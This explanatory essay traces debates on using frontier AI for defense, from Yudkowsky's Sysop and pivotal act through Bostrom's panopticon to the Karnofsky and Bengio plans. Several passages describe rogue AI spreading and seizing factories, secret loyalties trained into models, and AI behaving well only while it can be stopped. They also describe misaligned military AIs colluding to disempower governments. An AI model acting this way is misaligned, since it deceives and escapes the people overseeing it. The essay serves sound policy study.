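# Defense by a few frontier AI systems and the concentration of power

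## The argument and what it assumes

An AI model that can find security flaws in a program is as useful to a thief as to the company that wants to fix them. Much the same is true of models that understand viruses or write persuasive text. The strongest of these systems come from a few frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that build AI at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other developers are some months behind, and not all of them are careful.

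One proposed answer is defensive deployment, which means quickly putting safe and powerful AI to work to limit the harm that less careful developers' systems can do. This could be as modest as a model that checks software for security flaws, or as ambitious as one that looks for dangerous AI wherever it runs and stops it. The ambitious form would need something like the powers of a police force to observe, search, judge and disable what belongs to others. Those powers would go to the few organizations able to build such a model, or to the governments that direct them. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether society has to accept this concentration of power, and about who could supervise the model if it does.

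### Six steps from spread to power

The argument that such a guard concentrates power runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI capabilities spread from the developers that first reach them to many others.
2. Only AI of comparable or greater strength can counter those capabilities in time.
3. A few developers hold that AI.
4. To counter the danger, they need access to other people's systems.
5. Whoever holds that access holds power over those people.
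6. Courts, legislatures, regulators and rival firms are too slow or too weak to contain that power.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made most of this argument in a few paragraphs of *Could a company overpower nations?*, a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It opens with the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already rely on AI to find and patch software flaws fast enough. Auditors may come to need it to catch fraud too fast and subtle for them to follow, and readers may need it against propaganda. Cotra thinks that if drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, keeping murder in check may take AI surveillance and drone police. The worry about power comes mostly from defenses like a drone police force, which watches everybody, rather than from ones that don't affect other people, such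 as a developer patching its own program.

Cotra then considers who would own the AI systems that provide protection. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in ability, until neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI could defend against the leader's system. The public might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", Claude being Anthropic's family of models. The police and army would depend on one supplier. If that supplier had trained its AI to obey the chief executive over the lawful chain of command, the government might as well be run by foreign double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. That would be exclusive access, in which a small group can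 use AI capabilities far beyond those available to everyone else.

Cotra, who would require companies to sell the models they use internally and to train them to obey the law over the company, bases the case more on dependence than on intrusion. If a state cannot police without its supplier, the supplier has power over it even without looking into any private computers. A large enough lead can therefore produce that power by itself, so refuting the claim about access to other people's systems is not enough to refute Cotra's argument.

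### How a capability can spread while the lead survives

The argument requires dangerous abilities to reach many people while the means of defense stay with few. These requirements seem to conflict, but Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can be met. As chips and algorithms improve, a given sum of money buys a better model. A large investor is the first to reach a new ability, then a middling company can afford it, and later an individual can. But each improvement that brings the ability within reach of smaller budgets also lets the large investor reach something beyond it. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developers to many others, therefore need not erode the lead. It does so once performance hits a ceiling, past which a better model no longer does the job noticeably better. The leaders'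 remaining advantage is then that they can afford to run more copies.

People can also obtain a model without training one. Spies can steal one, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer seeing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research group that published this estimate, also found that the lag in general ability averaged four months in the first part of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that two slightly older open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months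 earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

A defender therefore has about half a year before an attacker can download the equivalent of a newly released model. The institute measures this gap from the release date, so its figures leave out the extra time a developer gains by holding a model back.

### Hardening and policing

The power that comes with the job depends on how the defender uses that time. Hardening makes targets more difficult to attack, for instance by fixing software flaws, and doesn't require watching or stopping anyone. Policing means finding and stopping dangerous actors or systems, which requires access to what others do.

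A software company that runs a strong model over its own code is hardening its software without entering anyone else's computers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the effect on large American firms that had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a gated release open only to users the developer has vetted. Compared with Chinese technology firms that lacked the model, these firms more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4% of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, though the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk could see that vendors issued fixes, but not whether users installed them.

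The most instructive case for policing is a fictional scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND, an American research organization, in which current and former officials and analysts played the President's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that the culprit is rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against the wishes of its operators and of society, and that it is spreading through machines worldwide and taking control of factories. The players wanted to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They discussed isolating infected data centers and, as an extreme option, using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also saw that the government had little ability to monitor the AI's behavior and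 would need information from the owners of the affected networks, and that people with the relevant skills mostly work for private companies. The exercise did not ask about concentrated power, but its players came to want access to other people's machines, and probably the help of a few firms to use it.

Hardening did well in the same exercises because it did not depend on knowing who the attacker was. Players listed stronger defenses for critical infrastructure among the measures they would not regret in any case, but they also listed isolating suspect data centers, which is policing rather than hardening. Hardening has a further appeal for anyone worried about the guard because, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, defenses good enough to stop a superintelligence would also stop a single AI company that tried to take over.

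Defense and offense, however, are different uses of the same tools. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) has a table that lists an offensive use beside each defensive ability: a model that detects vulnerabilities in one's own program can find them in a target's, and one that writes and tests patches can write exploits. A developer whose model hardens much of the world's software therefore also has an excellent tool for breaking into whatever remains unpatched. It can also choose whom to protect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defensive advantage goes to those who can obtain, afford and operate the most capable systems, and that a foreign supplier or its government can withdraw those systems.

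### What policing would involve

Policing requires detecting that something dangerous is happening, attributing it to someone or something, and intervening. These three operations look different on networks, in AI laboratories and in communications.

On networks, detection means watching traffic and the behavior of machines for signs of a hostile agent. Only the owners can see most of this activity. Attribution means working out who runs the agent, if anyone does, and perhaps capturing a copy to study. Who runs it matters a great deal for how to respond. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if they suspected China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if they suspected a rogue AI, and it would be hard to do both. Intervention means entering machines and disabling them, or cutting them off. Pilz and colleagues predicted in 2023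 that cyber defenses might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act in real time without human oversight. An AI guard is useful because it acts quickly, but this leaves people less time to approve its decisions beforehand.

In laboratories the defender's targets are other developers, who may have attacked nobody. Detection starts from computing power, since large training runs need large clusters of chips and cloud companies can ask customers who they are. Attribution means establishing who is behind a rented cluster and whether the model in training is dangerous, which is hard to judge without an inspection. For intervention, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates restrictions on training, on inference (running a finished model) and on post-training (modifying it further). Once someone has trained a dangerous system, limits on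 training come too late, and the defender has to reach the machines that run it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which might lead to a global halt. States might also act alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which each state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Rising efficiency makes all of this more intrusive over time, because a capability that needs a giant data center this year will need a smaller one later, and inspectors will have to check more buildings to find it.

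Communications include both private messages and the requests people type into AI models. By Anthropic's account, in September 2025 it detected someone using its models to attack about thirty organizations, judged that the Chinese state was probably behind it, banned the accounts and alerted the victims and the authorities. Anthropic could detect the attacks because the attackers used its own service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider would have had a record of their requests, and a defender would have had to inspect the machines or the attackers' messages. Protecting people from AI manipulation may also require monitoring private communications, as Pilz and colleagues observe. A firm that reads its customers' requests usually does so under a contract, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* points out that private organizations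 routinely impose terms that would seem draconian coming from a state.

### Three possible holders

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, including when others resist. In AI defense, that actor could be any of three parties, and each calls for different safeguards.

The AI company itself is one possible source of a power grab. Besides having exclusive access to its systems, it might train a secret loyalty into them, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how such systems could work throughout the economy, government and military, appearing to serve society while constantly looking for ways to advance the interests of those they secretly serve. Someone would have to find the loyalty before the systems went into use. This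 is one reason for proposals to place embedded evaluators inside AI companies, where these outside examiners would have continuing access similar to that of employees.

A government that directs the firm has legal authority, soldiers and prisons that the firm lacks. Giving that government control of the defending AI systems may solve the problem of a company with too much power but create a worse one. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them.

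The AI itself could be the holder if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Any permissions granted for defense would then go to the threat itself. Cotra adds that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries would probably have had similar training, and that if both were misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even without sharing a goal. Measures against one holder can also strengthen another. For example, several equally strong companies would keep each other in check, but companies in a close race have less time to make their AI safe.

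### Where the argument is most open to dispute

Few people who follow the measurements dispute that AI capabilities spread. The claim that only comparable AI can counter them is much less certain, and whether it holds probably varies by field. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants the United States to build "AI that can fight back", but a stronger AI doesn't help where attack is inherently easier than defense. Even a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed, and screening orders for synthetic DNA might do more. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* estimates that the attacker has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber, but labels these estimates speculative. It is also unclear how many defenders software needs. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looked at "Black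 October", a series of critical flaws revealed that month, and guessed that more and more people and resources were going into patching. If so, many people are defending software, but it is unclear how much they rely on the leading developers' models.

How many developers hold the needed AI depends partly on their own choices, because they can publish their models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), release can narrow the gap between privileged actors and poorer ones, while increasing what defenders, sophisticated adversaries and opportunists can do. People may agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to accept the tradeoff.

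The need for access to other people's systems depends on how much protection hardening can provide. Nobody knows this for fields outside software, and Mosk's results only begin to answer it for software. The step from access to power is sounder, as long as it isn't taken to establish extreme concentration. Stead and Hobbs reserve that term for cases where a small group acquires power through AI, uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result beyond challenge. Police-like reach would supply the power, but disempowerment and entrenchment would take further acts, and someone might stop the group at either point.

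The last step of the argument is that no one would stop them. Legal limits are a real check on the guard, but they may also cause it to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* says that a lawful defender must respect property and borders, while its opponent can hack servers and steal money. Without the owner's consent, perhaps only an official police AI could act against a hostile system, and only once that system had broken the law. Legislators could loosen these limits, but every permission that helps the guard against a rogue AI also gives whoever controls the guard more power to abuse.

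## 2001 to 2022: guardian AI, universal surveillance and the single decisive act

The idea of an AI that guards everyone is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a near-book-length design for an AI that would reliably act for people's benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it through the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer, a superintelligent AI acts as something like an operating system for all the matter in a solar system. The AI could stop one person from injuring another, much as a computer refuses to open a file for a user who lacks permission.

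No guard could have more reach than this. Yudkowsky thought that people fear power because they live among humans, who evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share that tendency. A Friendly AI would itself have to decide whether to acquire such power and how much of the future to decide, so the main check on it would be its own character.

The book also proposes a way for the programmers to check the AI while it is still growing. If a system that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day suddenly makes 50,000, it should alert them and stop improving until they have looked into it. Nobody outside the project takes part in this check. Yudkowsky feared that news of an AI racing past human ability could start a worldwide panic, so if an AI did this, he wanted the project to call one specialist at his own institute, who would tell nobody else, "including me".

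The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" as a general term for arrangements of this kind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security.

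Bostrom argued for a singleton because it could solve problems that many independent powers cannot, such as arms races. He also thought one could form without anyone's consent, if some agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. People now fear that frontier developers could do this. Bostrom saw the possibility partly as a reason to favor a singleton, since one that people set up beforehand might share the benefits more fairly.

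His main worry was that nobody could correct a bad singleton. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run countries give reformers something to copy. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbors, and if its surveillance were good enough to prevent challenges from within, it might last forever.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a more temporary guardian might be the best path forward. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would hold off the Singularity either forever or until people understand how to bring it about well. The Singularity is the point at which machines far smarter than people transform the world. A summary on the Alignment Forum,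 a site for AI safety research, adds that the Nanny would be connected to a global surveillance network and would control humanity's robots.

*Nanny AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, includes limits in the Nanny's design. People could prompt the AI to reinterpret its goals, and at a set time it would yield control to another AI. But it would also prevent any technological development that would hinder it, which could include whatever people needed to remove it if it failed to step down. The handover would then depend entirely on the original programming. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a Friendly AI. If they are right, limiting the AI's role does not make it much easier to trust. Goertzel accepted that the Nanny would be risky but thought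 the alternative was worse.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's later and better-known argument for policing, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starts from cheap weapons and a few malicious people, whereas Goertzel and Yudkowsky started from superintelligence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

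Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

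The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or something equally bad, such as world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

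- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No mechanism can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

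Milder remedies don't work against every black ball. Threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already widely available. The remaining option is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction.

Bostrom illustrates universal surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Encryption would give no protection, because the cameras would record what people type. Bostrom says he chose the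 Orwellian name on purpose.

He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, and savings from reducing ordinary crime might more than cover it. He offers $140 as an affordable price and does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019. The AI would only sort recordings, but whoever supplied it would have a large say in what counts as suspicious.

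Preventive policing does little to address rivalry between states. If two powers each have a strong incentive to strike first, better surveillance at home may even make war more likely. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race for superintelligence, where the leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to someone more reckless. These cases require global governance that can compel states. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose its scheme on everyone else would be enough.

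### Why policing pushes toward total coverage

A simple calculation shows why a police force facing this kind of danger would want to watch nearly everyone. Suppose that 1,000,000 people or groups are capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%, so the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To bring that risk under 1%, the police would have to stop about 99% of these actors, leaving only about 10,000 free to act.

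More generally, let N be the number of actors, p the yearly chance for each, and c the share whom the police stop. The yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(N(1 − c)), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Np(1 − c)) when p is small. The table shows this risk for a million actors, at the original p and at a tenth of it.

| Share of actors stopped | Risk if each has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance | Risk if each has a 1-in-10,000,000 chance |
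|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Stopping half of all would-be attackers would be a remarkable achievement for any real police force, but it would still leave a 39% risk each year. Stopping 99% would reduce the risk to 1% a year, which compounds to about 63% over a century. To keep the risk for the whole century under 1%, the police would have to stop 99.99%.

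The last column shows how hardening can reduce the need for policing. If patched software or faster vaccines make each actor ten times less likely to succeed, the police need to stop only about 90% of them. If hardening cuts the chance a hundredfold, the yearly risk drops to about 1% with no policing.

The calculation assumes that the actors succeed or fail independently. Real attackers copy one another and often depend on the same method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method works at all, and that if it does, each actor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that year. The average chance per actor is still one in a million, but the risk for the year is now about 10% instead of 63%, because all the catastrophes would fall in the 10% of cases where the method works. The police would still have to stop about 99% of the actors to bring the risk under 1%.

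It matters more whether the police can tell who is dangerous. The calculation treats all actors alike. If 10,000 people on a list posed 99% of the danger, the police could leave everyone else alone. Bostrom mentions a partial panopticon of this kind, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. But the police would need to know a great deal about people who are not on the list to make it accurate. With poor information, they would punish many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

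*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique from the Effective Altruism Forum, also disputes the number of dangerous people, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, Ćirković (2025) proposes shrinking this group, the "apocalyptic residual", further and mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie.

Bostrom had already argued that reducing the number of would-be attackers would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastation might take thousands of attackers or just one. If every order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers reduces the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Policing that stops only half of them achieves little for the same reason.

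### The danger of a lasting despotism

In his paper, Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance because he considered them well known. But he does warn that it could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the panopticon, accepts that Bostrom argues for the panopticon only "pro tanto", as one consideration to weigh against others.

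In a note, Bostrom imagines rulers with a centralized AI police force that can suppress any resistance and robots that can replace their workers. Such rulers could kill much of their own population without facing revolt or economic collapse, though he adds that they would also have less reason to. He accepts that building the panopticon carries a risk even if it stays switched off, and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

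The economist Bryan Caplan had warned earlier that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", excerpted on Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that the number involves guesswork.

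According to draft highlights published by Econlib (2005), the major totalitarian regimes had little in their favor except that they were fairly short-lived. Killings in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Chinese people could return to relatively normal lives. This history offers limited comfort about a world regime, which would have no foreign rivals to overtake it and no freer country for its people to flee to. Bostrom had said that a bad singleton would lack these protections.

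Someone who cares about the distant future could reasonably accept a larger risk of losing 15% of humanity to avoid a smaller risk of permanent despotism, because humanity might recover from the deaths, terrible as they would be, but not from the despotism. This case for putting despotism first does not depend on Caplan's 5% figure. It is much weaker when a technology could kill everyone, because extinction is permanent too.

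Bostrom's paper has the best answer to Caplan. If a catastrophe comes first, frightened governments may rush to build a surveillance system with few safeguards. A careful project begun in calmer times could make that rushed system unnecessary, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. The careful system could require several independent parties to approve its operation, and show each official only the information they legitimately need. Bostrom adds that protection against mass destruction might be worth some increase in the risk of totalitarianism.

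Bostrom's answer works only if the careful project stays careful. He concedes that someone might subvert it, that design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and that it might inspire others to build systems without the same democratic safeguards. His answer shows that refusing to build anything does not rule out despotism, but not that the careful system would be safer.

### The pivotal act

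The panopticon would take many years to build, but Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about a guardian AI that might have only months to act. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky would settle for an AGI that probably leaves some people alive, and thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

He reasons that the necessary chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He estimates that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Careful developers who hold back only delay the day when a careless one gains that ability. He concludes that while few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", which prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. The term once had a wider meaning. LessWrong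 defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and keeps the definition strict so that researchers cannot present merely useful work as decisive.

Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that developers use to train and run AI. Tiny machines would have to find these chips all over the world. He says he does not advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would need. He chose it because he thinks every known pivotal act is too far outside acceptable opinion to propose openly.

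He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop other developers. This version of the guardian AI defends entirely through police-like power, which its makers would have to give it without having been able to test it safely at full strength.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had criticized such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first developer of AGI should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. Critch agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he does not think it follows that a company should use its AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware.

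Critch argues that the harm begins as soon as a company adopts such a plan. The company would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. It would be suspicious of new employees who disagreed. Departing employees would tell rival firms about the plan, and those firms would fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then race harder and take more risks. If the company did build a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act quickly, before anyone could stop it or prepare a defense.

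Critch preferred to persuade outsiders. He thought a developer would probably have other surprising capabilities well before AGI and could demonstrate them to influential people who had not believed in the danger. These people could then help regulate the technology. He did want humanity to be able to destroy the hardware of an AI that had escaped onto the internet, as long as AI developers were not the ones planning to build the weapons for this.

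He originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulatory efforts. After a reader complained that the word blurred several different claims, he wrote instead of efforts "from a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording makes consent the criterion but doesn't specify whose consent is enough.

Another reader identified what is probably the main disagreement. People who favor pivotal acts assume that most organizations do not share their fear of AI. If so, assigning enforcement to the United Nations does not help if nobody can persuade it to act. Critch expected evidence to change minds in time, and his opponents did not.

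Later in June 2022, Critch replied directly to *AGI Ruin* in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He proposed an "AI immune system" that would combine a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices for disabling equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Different states and companies would build and install different parts. The change would be gradual, and no single organization would alarm the others by trying to transform the world alone.

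Yudkowsky responded in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether "way more secure" meant secure against a superhuman attacker. Another commenter pointed out that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be large and complex, which would probably leave it open to hacking, and that a rogue AI might break into the alarm before anyone could use it.

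Yudkowsky is right that dividing the immune system among many owners would not reduce what it could monitor or destroy. But more organizations would have to agree before anyone could misuse the whole system. That would protect well against a single ambitious company, though not against a coalition of the owners. Securing the internet, unlike using the pulse emitters, is a form of hardening, and the better it worked, the fewer attackers the police would have to stop.

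## 2022 to 2024: defense by cautious developers, or by many hands

In December 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the development of powerful AI to a race through a minefield. Every developer wants to be ahead, but one that moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers. If a careful company drops out, the danger remains because careless companies keep running. Karnofsky asked what a company should do if it expects to build extremely powerful AI soon, and what it should do about everyone else once its own AI is safe.

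Yudkowsky's answer earlier that year had been the pivotal act, in which the first developer uses its AI to stop all the others. Karnofsky hoped instead for a longer effort by many organizations. He divided companies and governments into "cautious" actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and "incautious" ones. The cautious actors would need enough combined power to "contain" the incautious, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. Stopping deployment requires policing, but hardening the likely targets enough might be all that is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

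To achieve containment, cautious actors would research how to align AI, measure and demonstrate its dangers, make deals to avoid racing, keep risky information from careless developers, and monitor the world for dangerous projects. They would also use their own AI for defense, which Karnofsky called defensive deployment. A developer should hold a system back as long as it might cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently, before less careful developers have anything as strong.

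It is hard to tell when that moment has come. If developers penalize a system whenever it behaves badly, they may teach it to behave well only while people can still stop it. How someone behaves before they have power over you tells you little about how they will behave once they have it, which Karnofsky called the "King Lear problem." The problem is especially bad for a guardian AI, because its job gives it powers it did not have during testing.

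### Who would authorize each use

Karnofsky had worked out the plan in more detail in an analysis of an imaginary company, Magma. Within a year, Magma could build AI that transforms the world, and it has six months to two years to make that AI safe before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. It works with an agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by treaty. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other.

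The table lists the main defensive uses of AI in his two pieces and who would approve them.

| Use of the AI | Kind of defense | Who would authorize it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching security flaws | Hardening | Customers; the agency might also require audits and patches |
| Competing with rogue AI for money and allies throughout the economy | Hardening | Customers |
| Searching public data, and data from the company's own products, for signs of rogue AI | Policing | The company |
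| Watching rival developers for signs of danger | Policing | The developers, by mutual agreement |
| Placing "monitor AIs" where they can detect and perhaps obstruct rogue AI | Policing | The agency, if it has enough authority |
| Monitoring the world for dangerous projects and interfering with them | Policing | Governments, through regulation, treaties or covert operations |
| Suppressing AI projects by cyberattack or military threat | Policing | Governments, on the agency's advice or orders |

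The mildest form of policing Karnofsky describes is an agreement between rival developers to let each other's AI look for signs of danger, ideally with systems that report only relevant information. The company under inspection would still have to trust a rival's AI near its trade secrets. Governments might monitor AI projects without permission, much as the United States watches for signs that other states are developing nuclear weapons, and might respond with anything from threats of sanctions to military attack.

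Magma would not use force itself, which is a real difference from the pivotal act. If nothing else worked, it could urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, though a well-respected agency would have more influence over those governments. Magma's AI might still supply the surveillance tools, weapons and methods of persuasion that the governments would use.

Hardening could become a source of power too. Karnofsky suggests that defensive products might go only to states that accept a regulatory regime, for example by letting the regulator monitor their AI projects and perhaps shut them down. A country that could not defend itself without those products would have little choice but to accept. The regime would then be deliberately using the kind of dependence Cotra worries about to enforce its rules.

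Karnofsky leaves open how Magma and the agency would decide which developers count as cautious, and therefore which ones receive sensitive information. The agency would be the natural judge, but in 2022 he thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator and wanted people to work out first how to monitor projects and test systems. A company that built very strong AI before such an agency existed would have to judge its rivals itself.

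Karnofsky also doubts that containment would always work. Attack may be so much easier than defense that dangerous AI would do catastrophic damage even if safe AI had several times its resources. The defenders would then have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment, which pushes toward monitoring everyone, as in Bostrom's panopticon. He can imagine the defenders, as a last resort, deploying AI that might itself cause a catastrophe because they believe other people's AI would be worse. He warns that anyone in this position will tend to believe the world is better off if they act first.

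Magma might have a political role even if it succeeds. Karnofsky would prefer to leave existing governments in place and make safe AI broadly available. But if several powers were making credible attempts to dominate the world, he thinks a company like Magma might help some "beneficial coalition" win.

### Bengio's network of nonprofit labs

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also wanted strong AI for defense but did not want a company like Magma to hold it. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) supported regulation but expected it to fail sometimes, because some countries would have weak rules, companies and armies might cut corners, and terrorists would ignore the law. He thought humanity needed a "Plan B" in case someone built a rogue AI anyway.

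Bengio imagines armies of AI accounts on social media, each studying the person it wants to influence before starting a conversation, and millions of computer viruses coordinating in ways no human team could devise. He thinks people need smarter-than-human AI to defend against an enemy that is smarter than they are, but admits nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such an AI would be safe.

Bengio's plan is for a group of democracies to support a network of research labs whose only mission is to defend humanity against rogue AI. The labs would be nonprofit organizations, independent of any government though mostly publicly funded. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organization would coordinate the labs, set their safety and governance standards, and perhaps pool their computing power and some of their money. It would also work with a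 body that represents all countries, such as the United Nations. Bengio hopes this link would keep a few rich countries from holding all the power at the expense of the Global South.

The labs would share their progress with one another, including advances in AI capabilities. If one lab created a rogue AI, that AI would face several good ones at least as capable. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have comparable AI to counterbalance it. Sharing would also speed up the research, because each lab could try its own approach and build on what the others learned. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary on Bengio's website, says the proposal hinges on avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power, with strong democratic governance.

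The labs would not publish their defensive methods, because attackers or a rogue AI with access to everything on the internet could design around them. Bengio would also keep advances in capability secret, since he expects people to build rogue AI from the latest published research and wants the defenders to stay ahead of it. The labs would still release safe, beneficial applications, for instance in medicine, and would probably share some safety methods with every country.

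Bengio concedes that a for-profit company could probably raise money faster. But its investors would want a growing share of the market, which is the economic dominance he wants to prohibit. The company would also keep its discoveries from competitors, so it might get far ahead and then lose control of an AI that nobody else could match. And it would be tempted to sacrifice safety, because an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

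A government running a national project might instead be tempted to use its AI to gain military or economic advantage over other countries, or to defeat political opponents at home. Bengio expects authoritarian rulers to make especially unsafe decisions about AI, because they face few checks on their mistakes and care mostly about keeping power. He therefore wants democracies to negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out these uses.

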